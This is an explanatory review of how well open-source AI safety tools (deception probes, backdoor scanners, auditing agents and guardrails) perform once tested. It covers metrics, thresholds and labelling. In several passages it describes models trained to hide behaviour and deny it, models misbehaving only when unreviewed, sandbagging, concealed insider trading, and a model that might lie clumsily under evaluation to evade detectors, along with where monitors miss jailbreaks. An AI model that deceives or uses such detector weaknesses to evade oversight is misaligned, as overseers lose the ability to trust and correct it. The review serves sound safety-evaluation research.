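# Advertised and validated capabilities of open-source AI safety tools

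## What safety tools promise and what counts as validation

An AI safety tool is software, or a released model, designed to find or block dangerous behaviour in an AI system. Many are open-source, meaning that their developers publish enough for outsiders to run and inspect them. A tool's advertised capability is what its developers claim it can do, whether in a paper, a README file, an announcement or a model card (the fact sheet released with a model). Its validated capability is what tests have shown it can do, on stated models and cases and at a stated rate of false alarms. The gap between the two is small for some tools and large for others, and a reader cannot tell which from the headline figure alone.

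### Four kinds of tool

A lie detector takes a model's answer, often with a record of the model's internal activity, and scores how likely the answer is to be a lie, meaning a statement that contradicts what the model has been shown to believe. A backdoor scanner examines a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and reports whether the model contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. An auditing agent is a language model that questions another model and describes any suspect behaviour in writing. A guardrail labels a message to or from a model as safe or unsafe.

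A guardrail checks conversations for unsafe content. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) prints the instructions that a guardrail receives: a list of unsafe content categories, the conversation, and a request to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and name any violated categories on a second line. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a model that adds a confidence score to the label, so that users can choose the threshold above which the tool raises an alarm.

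An auditing agent's output needs more interpretation. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built an agent that converses with a target model and then submits ten guesses about what the target is hiding. A second language model judges whether any of the ten is right. An audit can therefore count as successful with nine wrong guesses, which matters a good deal to anyone who would have to follow them up.

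### Probes and model organisms

Many lie detectors are probes. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list as input. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get a score, *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations, *w* the weights and *b* the constant. The probe raises an alarm when *s* exceeds a threshold.

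A probe's weights come from labelled examples. One widely used recipe, which *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adopted from earlier work, pairs short factual statements with instructions that encourage either honesty or deception. Training then finds the weights that best separate the two groups, and at run time the probe's score for an answer is the average over its tokens. The probe picks up whatever distinguishes the two groups, which may be honesty or something that happens to accompany it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) ran eight linear probes from earlier papers through three tests that separate truth from things that usually accompany it, such as obeying instructions, and every probe failed at least one test.

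Researchers need cases with known answers to test a detector, and they often create these cases themselves. A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues made theirs from Llama 3.3 70B, which has public weights. They trained half of the models on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 showing the unwanted behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. Some of the resulting models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers used a second round of training to teach them not to. They combined 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling each and two ways of suppressing confession to produce 56 models.

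The main advantage of a model organism is that testers know which flaw it was meant to have, though that flaw may be weak or absent. The same team also released versions made from a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used only the seven of these that showed the intended behaviour clearly enough by criteria fixed in advance. If a detector finds nothing in an organism whose flaw barely took hold, it has not necessarily missed anything.

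### What "open-source" covers

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its definition requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. People often use the term more loosely. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most of the leading models that people call "open source" are open-weight, because their releases leave out the training pipeline or the datasets. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) adds that releasing the weights does not ensure transparency or reproducibility while other critical parts stay closed.

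How outsiders can check a safety tool depends on whether its code, weights, data or only its method is public. With the code, they can rerun the original experiment and see how the developers set the threshold. With the weights, they can try the tool on new cases. With the data, they can inspect the labels and look for overlap between training and test material. If only the method is public, they must rebuild the tool, and if their version does worse, they cannot be sure whether the fault is theirs or the developers'.

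Open-source safety tools vary in what they release. Sheshadri and colleagues published models, training data, agent and evaluation code. *ToxScreen* (2026), a test suite for backdoor scanners, comes with its poisoned models and evaluation code. *OpenGuardrails* calls its system "fully open-source" and lists a guard model, a deployment platform and a collection of translated safety datasets among its releases.

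Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, showed how much this can matter when they rebuilt the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while raising false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. Cooney and colleagues could match that figure only by setting the threshold as the released code did, which differed from the method described in the paper. With the threshold set as the paper described, the share caught on one role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. Without the code, they would have failed to replicate the result and not known why.

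The discrepancy had been in the public code all along, though. A public repository means people can inspect the code, and a download count shows that people have downloaded the tool, but neither is evidence that anyone has compared its output with known answers.

### A false claim, an untested claim and a stretched claim

*Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) uses the term "claim-reality gap" for the difference between what machine-learning researchers say a method will do and what it does. The paper argues that no mechanism holds researchers to account when a method doesn't work as advertised. Its examples come from fields such as face recognition and medicine, but the idea also applies to safety tools. However, the term groups together several faults that call for different responses.

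A claim is false when a fair test contradicts it. The 96% figure was false in this sense for the method as the paper described it. Such an error can occur without bad faith when a few lines of code don't do what the researchers believed, and the remedy is a correction.

An untested claim may well be true. Kane and colleagues look for hidden behaviour by training a small fraction of a model's adjustable parameters on examples of the behaviour and measuring how easily the model learns it. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer parameters to learn it. They state in their abstract that they did not compare the method with simpler alternatives in a realistic audit. If they had advertised it as ready for such audits, that claim would have been untested, and a critic would have had no more evidence that it was false than they had that it was true.

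The third fault is harder to spot because the underlying result is sound. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) discusses a system that scores highly on a mathematics benchmark. One could conclude from the same score that the system accurately solves textbook linear algebra problems, or that it has reached expert-level mathematical reasoning. The second conclusion needs much more support, starting with evidence that the benchmark measures reasoning at all.

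Lie detection is a closely parallel case. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt a probe and measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The probe reached a median of 0.85 on models instructed to lie and 0.52 on models trained to lie. It is fair to say that the probe detects lies induced by a prompt, but "detects lies" is too broad because it includes cases where the probe did little better than guessing. Anyone making the broader claim can either narrow the wording or run wider tests.

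### Six levels of evidence

How broad a claim can be depends on the kind of test that supports it. The ordering below is a working scheme, not an established standard, and all six tools in it are invented.

| Level | What someone has shown | An invented tool at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The code runs | The tool installs and returns an output | A lie detector that gives every transcript a score, which nobody has compared with known answers |
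| 2. The authors' cases | It gives right answers on the cases used to build it | A backdoor scanner that finds the triggers in the ten poisoned models on which its authors tuned it |
| 3. Held-out cases of the same kind | It gives right answers on fresh cases from the same source | A guardrail trained on 8,000 messages from one forum and tested on 2,000 others from that forum |
| 4. New kinds of case and other models | It still works when the material and the model change | A probe trained on lies about geography that also catches invented sales figures, in two model families absent from its development |
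| 5. An independent test | People with no stake in the tool confirm it on cases they chose | An auditing agent that a university group runs on model organisms the agent's authors have never seen |
| 6. Real use | It catches real problems at a known cost in false alarms | A guardrail on a company's help desk, where staff check random samples of both blocked and passed messages for six months |

The step from level 3 to level 4 deserves the most suspicion. Testing a tool on held-out cases of the same kind guards against memorisation, but not against the tool learning a quirk that all the examples share, because the held-out cases share it too. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) shows what a level 4 test involves. It trains probes on models instructed to deceive, then tests them on three new kinds of lie: models deny knowing an answer when a user states a harmful purpose,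 pick a different answer under similar pressure, or contradict their established description of themselves. Even this test is incomplete, because only Llama, of the four models studied, has data for all three kinds, and Gemma has data for one.

Few tools fit neatly into one level. Kane and colleagues tested theirs first on five model organisms of their own, then on seven that others had built, and finally on a behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, sometimes generates false claims that it has run code. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters brought out this behaviour at 64% of the strength that full training produced, compared with 0% for two control behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. This is good level 4 evidence, but it is not level 5 because the tool's inventors ran every test themselves.

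Level 5 concerns who did the testing, while the levels on either side of it concern what the tool was tested on. An independent group that only reruns the original test cases has confirmed level 2 or 3, which is useful but narrow. Adoption does not amount to level 6, because a company can install a guardrail on level 1 evidence and never check what it lets through. *OpenGuardrails* describes its tool as "production-grade", which is a claim about real use that a benchmark score cannot settle. Level 6 evidence is scarce for AI safeguards in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, names limited evidence of effectiveness across diverse real-world uses as a key challenge. It also says that current methods for monitoring a model's internal computation for signs of deception "lack robustness and reliability".

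### Why a spam filter is easier to validate

A spam filter, like a guardrail, takes in text and outputs a label, and its makers also face opponents who adapt. But they have an enormous supply of real spam to work with. When the filter misses some, the recipient recognises it at once and can report it with a click, which gives the makers a new labelled example.

Builders of deception detectors worry most about strategic deception, in which a system gives someone a false belief in order to reach a goal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. Some incidents look deceptive, but confirming one means establishing what the model believed and what goal it was pursuing, since a false statement can also come from error, role-play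 or a trained reflex.

Whether a model has a backdoor is clear enough once someone has the trigger, but the trigger is hard to find. *ToxScreen* assumes an auditor who has the model's weights but not its training data, which an attacker may have deleted. The model behaves like any other until the trigger appears, so if a scanner passes a downloaded model as clean, nobody may ever learn whether the result was correct.

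Ordinary questioning can also fail to expose hidden misbehaviour. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when told that no one would review their answers, and five matching models that never misbehaved. They then tried ten known techniques for eliciting hidden behaviour, which produced apparent signs of it at indistinguishable rates in the two groups. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could be even harder to detect if it recognised a test. Cooney and colleagues raise the possibility that such a model would lie clumsily while researchers evaluated a detector and save its subtler lies for later. They knew of no study that had examined this directly for lie detection.

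Model organisms supply only some of the missing examples, and for lies they introduce a circularity. To prove that an organism is lying, its makers must show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. The test set then contains only lies that some method could catch. Cooney and colleagues verified their organisms' beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning, and their best detector, which scored 0.82, read the same reasoning. They attributed its lead partly to this way of verifying beliefs.

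Smith and colleagues allow that a detector trained on simple cases might also work on strategic deception. They object that nobody can currently demonstrate this, and a developer deciding whether to halt a release because of an alarm would need that demonstration.

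## How a detector's headline figure is calculated

Most detectors give each case a score, and the headline figure summarises how those scores compare with the right answers. Suppose a lie detector gives three deceptive responses scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and four honest responses scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Someone has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. If they choose 0.5, the detector raises two correct alarms (0.9 and 0.8) and one false alarm (0.7). It misses the lie that scored 0.3 and passes the other three honest responses.

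### Metrics at one threshold and across all of them

The standard metrics are ratios of these four outcomes. The formulas below follow *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015). TP stands for correct alarms ("true positives"), FP for false alarms, FN for misses and TN for correct passes.

| Metric | Formula | What it measures | In the example |
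|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of bad cases flagged | 2/3 = 67% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of harmless cases flagged | 1/4 = 25% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of alarms that are correct | 2/3 = 67% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | Share of all cases judged correctly | 5/7 = 71% |

In many papers, recall is called the "true positive rate" or "sensitivity". Cooney and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and TN / (TN + FP).

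These figures change with the threshold. At 0.25, the same detector catches all three lies but also flags two of the four honest responses. AUROC avoids the choice by comparing scores directly:

AUROC = P(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ P(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻)

Here *S*⁺ is the score of a random bad case and *S*⁻ is the score of a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half a win. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, and the deceptive response scores higher in ten of them, which gives an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.83. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the same probability.

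### When bad cases are rare

A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate is 97% accurate on a balanced test, which has as many deceptive responses as honest ones. The right-hand column below shows how the same detector would perform on a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive.

| | 1,000 deceptive, 1,000 honest | 100 deceptive, 999,900 honest |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 950 | 95 |
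| Misses | 50 | 5 |
| False alarms | 10 | 9,999 |
| Correct passes | 990 | 989,901 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 99% |
| Precision | 99% | 0.94% |

Recall and the false positive rate are the same in both columns, because recall is calculated only from deceptive responses and the false positive rate only from honest ones. Precision also depends on the ratio of honest to deceptive responses, which is almost 10,000 to one in the second column, and more than 99% of the alarms there are false. Accuracy rises slightly, but a user learns very little from it, because software that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate on the same material.

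The share of bad cases in the material is the base rate, π. With recall *R* and false positive rate *F*, precision follows directly:

Precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

In the million-response example, the false positive rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500 for half the alarms to be correct.

Even with 0.94% precision, the detector may be useful, depending on how its alarms are checked. It narrows the search from one lie in 10,000 responses to about one in 106 alarms, which could be valuable if a quick automated check follows. If a person spends two minutes on each alarm, finding those 95 lies takes about 336 hours.

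*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has redirected. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that also included normal cases, and no evaluation varied that share. The paper also tested its own detectors, one of which had an AUROC of 0.879, with 77.1% recall and a 19.2% false positive rate. About half of the test cases were attacks, so roughly 80% of that detector's alarms were correct. If 2% of cases were attacks, 7.6% of its alarms would be correct, or about 12 false alarms for each correct one.

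The kind of harmless material also affects the figure. That 7.6% is based on the test's own mix of ordinary harmless sessions and deliberately difficult ones. Abbasi and colleagues calculated 11.7% for ordinary sessions alone and 3.9% for difficult ones alone.

Some researchers now state the base rate they assume. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour before it happens, calculates precision at a base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its alarms are correct. At a base rate of 8%, a monitor with 75% recall can meet that standard with a false positive rate of 2.8%. If only one case in 10,000 were bad, fewer than three in every 1,000 of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. The base rate of strategic deception is especially uncertain because there are few confirmed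 examples.

### Two detectors with the same AUROC

AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing results across test sets. However, it averages over all false positive rates, including ones that no user would accept.

Two invented detectors show how different score patterns can give the same AUROC. In detector A, 90% of bad cases outscore every harmless case, and the other 10% are spread evenly among the harmless ones. A bad case from that 10% has a 50% chance of outscoring a random harmless case, so the AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. In detector B, 90% of harmless cases score below every bad case, and the other 10% are spread evenly among the bad ones, which also gives an AUROC of 0.95.

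When each threshold is set so that 1% of harmless cases raise an alarm, detector A's threshold is near the top of the harmless scores, and about 90% of bad cases score above it. For detector B, a tenth of harmless cases have scores mixed in with those of the bad cases. The 1% of harmless cases that raise an alarm are the top tenth of that group, and only the top tenth of bad cases score as high.

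| False positive rate | Recall of detector A | Recall of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.1% | 10% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 100% |

B has a higher true positive rate than A only when the false positive rate is above about 9%. A user who can tolerate at most 1% false positives therefore needs A, which can't be determined from the AUROC.

Real detectors can behave like B. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for false claims in AI agents' reports to users. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a 1% false positive rate, 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. The paper counted recall per run and false positives per harmless turn within a run, so the two rates have different units.

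Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports that a monitor that read an agent's activations had an AUROC of 0.922 for predicting whether the agent would carry out an attacker's planted instruction. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the monitor caught none of 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and labels the result insufficiently supported.

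*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argued for reporting recall at a low false positive rate before these monitors existed. It dealt with attacks that infer whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. Such an attack may do only slightly better than chance on average and still confidently identify a few people, who lose their privacy as a result.

AUROC suits some research questions. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it as the main metric because it measures how well a model's internal activity separates truthful from deceptive states. The paper leaves the trade-off with false positives to later work. A high AUROC is good evidence that a signal exists, but it does not establish that the signal would make a usable alarm.

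### What a small sample can support

Even a false positive rate of zero can be weak evidence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the relevant bound for early medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

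(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a detector raises no false alarms on 50 clean cases, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 5.8%, so it could still flag 58,000 of every million harmless responses. For 13 clean cases, the number of clean models in one test of a backdoor scanner, the bound is 20.6%. For larger samples, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of clean cases. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial recorded no harm, and the same caution applies to a detector with no recorded false alarms.

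The bound also limits how strict a threshold researchers can justify. If they set the threshold at the highest score among their clean cases, the formula gives the upper bound on the false positive rate for new cases of the same kind. That bound falls below 5% only with at least 59 clean cases. One of Gao's experiments had 23 independent clean cases, which gives a bound of 12.2%, so Gao set no threshold, even for an allowed false positive rate of 10%.

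Recall is also uncertain when a test has few bad cases. The probe that Zhang and colleagues tested caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs (18.9%) at the strictest threshold, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 34%. The result of none in 38 is still informative, because the zero-event formula puts the monitor's recall below 7.6% with 95% confidence, at least for cases like those in the test.

These calculations require independent cases. Ten attempts by an agent at one task are not independent, so counting them separately makes the sample look larger than it is. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If each check has false positive rate *p* and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Gao calculates that a 5% rate per check becomes 40.1% over ten checks and 64.2% over twenty. A user therefore needs to know whether a published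 rate is per message, per turn or per task.

### Why a threshold can fail on new data

A threshold is a fixed score, but new material can shift all the scores. If every score rises by the same amount, AUROC stays the same because each bad case still outscores the same harmless cases. However, many harmless cases may now score above the threshold.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured this in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. The study set thresholds that flagged 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these, depending on the language model. With only 200 prompts used to set the threshold, chance could explain rates up to about 9%. MTK's developers had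 also used Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, and fresh Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, so the threshold was too low for real traffic.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms close to 5%, but on Llama-2 it cut MTK's average recall over twelve jailbreak families from 96.5% to 57%. The threshold behind the higher figure had flagged 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts.

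Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on four areas of work and tested it on a fifth. The detector counted an agent's calls to particular software tools, but none of the fifth area's tools had appeared in training. The empty counts added a constant to every score, which pushed all sessions towards "attack". The false positive rate rose from 12–32% to 50–72%. AUROC fell only to 0.74–0.86, so much of the ranking was preserved even though the threshold became useless.

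*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) evaluates guardrails that look for similarities between texts, with a threshold that produced no false alarms in 192 harmless replies. The zero-event bound on the false-alarm rate for 192 cases is 1.5%. When the researchers changed the wording of the requests and the format of the source documents, the threshold flagged 7.8% of harmless replies from one model and 35.9% from another. For the first model, the stricter threshold also cut the number of real problems caught from 11 of 19 to 1. A larger clean sample would not have prevented this failure, because the bound applies only to new cases from the same source as the old ones. Since both wording and format changed, the results don't show which caused the failure.

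Some developers choose the recall they want and accept whatever false positive rate results, so the uncertainty is in the false positive rate. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), lie detectors trained on one dataset and used on another flagged more than 30% of truthful responses from Qwen models at 90% recall.

*SpecGuard* (2026), which describes a detector that looks for backdoor activity while a model is running, recommends setting a new threshold on representative traffic rather than retraining the detector for every dataset. The detector's signal remained on four kinds of input, but the normal range of scores differed between structured tasks and open-ended summaries. Setting a new threshold works only if the scores still separate backdoor activity from harmless cases, and it requires representative harmless cases that a new user may not have.

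### What an average across tasks can hide

Headline figures often average over many tasks, which conceals how the successes are distributed. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined this practice in claims that a model is "state of the art", meaning the best so far. The paper covers ten public leaderboards for language, speech, vision, video, tables of data and time series. Oh took the top 20 models on each, or 14 on the two time-series boards, and compared every pair, which gave 190 or 91 comparisons per leaderboard. In each pair, Oh asked whether the model with the better average also passed three tests:

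- **Effect size.** The average difference between the two models, divided by the standard deviation of the differences across tasks, must exceed 0.2.
- **Win rate.** The model must do better on more than 60% of the tasks.
- **Breakdown point.** Reversing the ranking must require the removal of more than 20% of the tasks. On a leaderboard with eight datasets, a lead fails if removing one dataset reverses it.

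Oh calls a comparison fragile if the winner fails at least one test. The share of fragile comparisons ranged from 39.47% on HELM MMLU, a 57-subject knowledge test, to 74.73% on a time-series leaderboard that scores models by squared error. The share fell to 61.54% when the same time-series models and datasets were scored by absolute error, because squaring allows one unusual dataset to dominate the average.

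Fragile comparisons were most frequent among the top-ranked models, where claims of superiority are most common. On HELM MMLU, 53.33% of comparisons among the top ten models were fragile, compared with 20.45% among the top sixty. Adding subjects did not reduce the rate, which was 30% with seven subjects and 39.47% with all 57.

One objection is that the tests are too strict, since a comparison counts as fragile if it fails any one of the three, and on HELM MMLU the separate failure rates were only 23% to 35%. But when Oh lowered the required win rate to half of the tasks, 35% to 75% of comparisons remained fragile. Another objection is that users often just want the model with the best average. Oh accepts this as a way to choose a model, but not as evidence that the model is better in general. The tests also cannot show whether a fragile result comes from a weak winner or from a benchmark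 whose tasks reward conflicting strengths, and none of the ten leaderboards ranks safety tools.

The same problem can be more harmful in safety detectors, because an attacker can choose the jailbreak that a detector misses, whereas someone choosing a general-purpose model may never need its weakest task. With a threshold set on real users' prompts, MTK caught an average of 74.2% of jailbreaks aimed at Llama-3. It caught 95.6% of one family but only one of 500 prompts in another, which adds a specially chosen string of characters to the request. Those 500 prompts all made the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a version with 850 different requests, and recall was still only 0.7%. Of the 16 combinations of a model and a detector that reads internal signals, 11 had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but recall below 20%.

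## Lie and deception detectors

Linear probes are among the lie detectors that need the least compute, because scoring an answer takes little more than one multiplication per activation. Researchers usually train them on instructions to lie or on lies requested by a prompt, and many published results come from tests on similar material. It is much less certain how well the probes catch other lies.

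### How to build a linear deception probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a widely copied probe by adapting an earlier method. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a version of the recipe that runs as follows:

1. Researchers take about 200 short factual statements and insert each one twice as if the model had written it. One copy follows the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world". The other copy has "deceptive" in place of "honest".
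2. They run the model on both copies and record the activations at one layer for every token of the statement except the last five. A fragment such as "The blue whale is the" can still end truthfully or falsely, so the probe cannot learn from the truth of the statement. The words are the same in both copies, and only the instruction differs.
3. They label each list of activations *h* with *y* = 1 if the instruction was deceptive and *y* = −1 if it was honest. Logistic regression then finds the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise Σ log(1 + e^(−*y*(*w* · *h* + *b*))) + λ‖*w*‖². The first term is small when deceptive copies score above zero and honest ones below it. The second penalises large weights, which tend to fit quirks of the examples. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of activations.
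4. To score a new answer with *T* tokens, they average over the tokens: *S* = (1/*T*) Σ (*w* · *h*ₜ + *b*).
5. They score a set of harmless answers and choose the threshold that only 1% of them exceed. Cooney and colleagues used Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers.

During the probe's training, the model does not choose any of the words attributed to it. The probe learns how an instruction to deceive changes the model's activations, and its developers hope the same change appears when a model deceives someone without being told to.

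Averaging can hide a short lie in a long answer. Suppose 10 tokens of a false claim score 3 each and the 90 truthful tokens around them score −1 each. The average is −0.6, below a threshold of zero.

Results are just as sensitive to how the threshold is set. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the original probe's code for step 5. The code took the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled from all the harmless answers, whereas the probe's paper described averaging the scores within each answer first. This difference accounts for the drop in recall that they found.

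### The original results and their caveats

Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on an evaluation). In the insider-trading test, a model acting as a trading bot receives an illegal tip, and its manager later asks whether it had inside information. The probe's training examples contained nothing about trading or evaluations, so this was substantial transfer.

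Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest answers and that small choices, such as which layer to read, could change its recall a great deal. Parrack and colleagues (2025) later found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive.

The results also depend on the model. When Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model, the mean AUROC over ten datasets was 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 on lies the prompt explicitly requested, 0.518 on sandbagging, and 0.374 on questions that pressured the model to contradict facts it knew. The last score is worse than guessing, because the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

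### Deciding which answers are lies

All of these figures depend on the test answers being labelled correctly. Bilal Chughtai, one of the original probe's developers, later questioned those labels with Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda. They describe three ways an answer that looks like strategic deception may be something else.

A model's false answer may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without planning to, while a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play could be doing either. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical, since a dog that whines regardless has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened. The same test could be applied to a model that Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023) trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice,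 by telling it that Alice already knows the right answer. If it still gives the wrong one, a conditioned response explains the behaviour better than an attempt to mislead her.

Some apparent lies in MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, may be role-play. In one test, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, which MASK's rules would count as dishonest, but it wrote the scene like a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write prompts like MASK's, it often answered that an AI safety researcher was. Gemini may therefore have expected its reader to recognise the scene as fiction, in which case it wasn't trying to create a false belief.

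The prompt may also have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. In MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity. "I am Qwen" may therefore be an honest mistake. If so, a perfect lie detector should not flag it, but a test that labels the answer a lie would count that correct result as a miss.

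Smith and colleagues assess several workarounds. The most practical is to look for statements the model believes to be false, regardless of why it makes them. Researchers can elicit such statements more easily than strategic deception, and they don't have to determine the model's goal. They do still need to know what the model believes, which is also difficult because models role-play and their beliefs can shift.

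Another workaround takes labels from the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly reliable. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing out a plan. But the method would label a model honest if it deceived without writing down its plan, so the test could not show whether a detector responds to deception itself or only to written plans to deceive.

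Researchers can also train a belief into a model and then train the model to deny it. But training directly shapes what a model does, so researchers still need to check whether it holds the belief, which is harder once it has learned to hide it. Beliefs that affect other behaviour are more promising. For example, a model that believes its user is a woman may reveal this in its advice even while denying it.

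AI agents carrying out tasks offer better evidence of what they believe, because their actions can contradict their words. But real incidents have many possible explanations, and Smith and colleagues doubt that current models deceive strategically in such settings. None of the workarounds provides a set of confirmed strategic deceptions. The first workaround does allow fair tests of the narrower claim that a tool detects lies, and most later studies use it.

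### Performance on unfamiliar lies

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) has become a standard test of this narrower claim. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models. In some of the lies, the model is following instructions to deceive. In others, it is concealing insider trading or avoiding giving hazardous information. Two of the datasets come from models trained to lie. The benchmark defines a model's belief as what the model consistently says when nothing is pushing it to lie.

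Kretschmar and colleagues set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. At that threshold, probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions had balanced accuracy close to chance on most of the datasets.

In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it knows. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset. Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe on a deeper layer and got 0.936, but at the benchmark's threshold it flagged none of the 139 lies. A language model that read the transcripts did best across the whole benchmark but also failed on this dataset, where the words "I do not know the answer" look the same whether or not they are true.

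Some of the apparent failures may be labelling errors, since a model that contradicts a wrong answer key has not necessarily lied. Cooney and colleagues used a model without safety refusals to check a related dataset, in which pressure to avoid harm leads models to choose wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The checker's answer differed from the answer key in 34% of Llama's samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Their manual spot checks suggested that about a third of the underlying questions might be faulty.

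Probes may also transfer poorly because many learn from text that the model did not write. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, tested this idea in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected and released about 200,000 examples of models' own answers in 12 settings. For each question, they first asked neutrally to record the model's belief, then applied pressure and looked for a contradiction. In one setting, a model picked the right move in a chess puzzle, then chose a worse one after they threatened in a prompt to delete it for playing too well.

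GPT-5 then reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each case, which changed about 25% of the labels. Many of the relabeled cases involved sycophancy, where a model adopts a user's mistaken opinion. The original labels had counted every shift toward the user's opinion as a lie, but adding an opinion to a prompt sometimes changes an answer at random.

Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models, instead of using probes, to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half. AUROC on the trained types rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Neither more training nor combining more datasets closed the gap.

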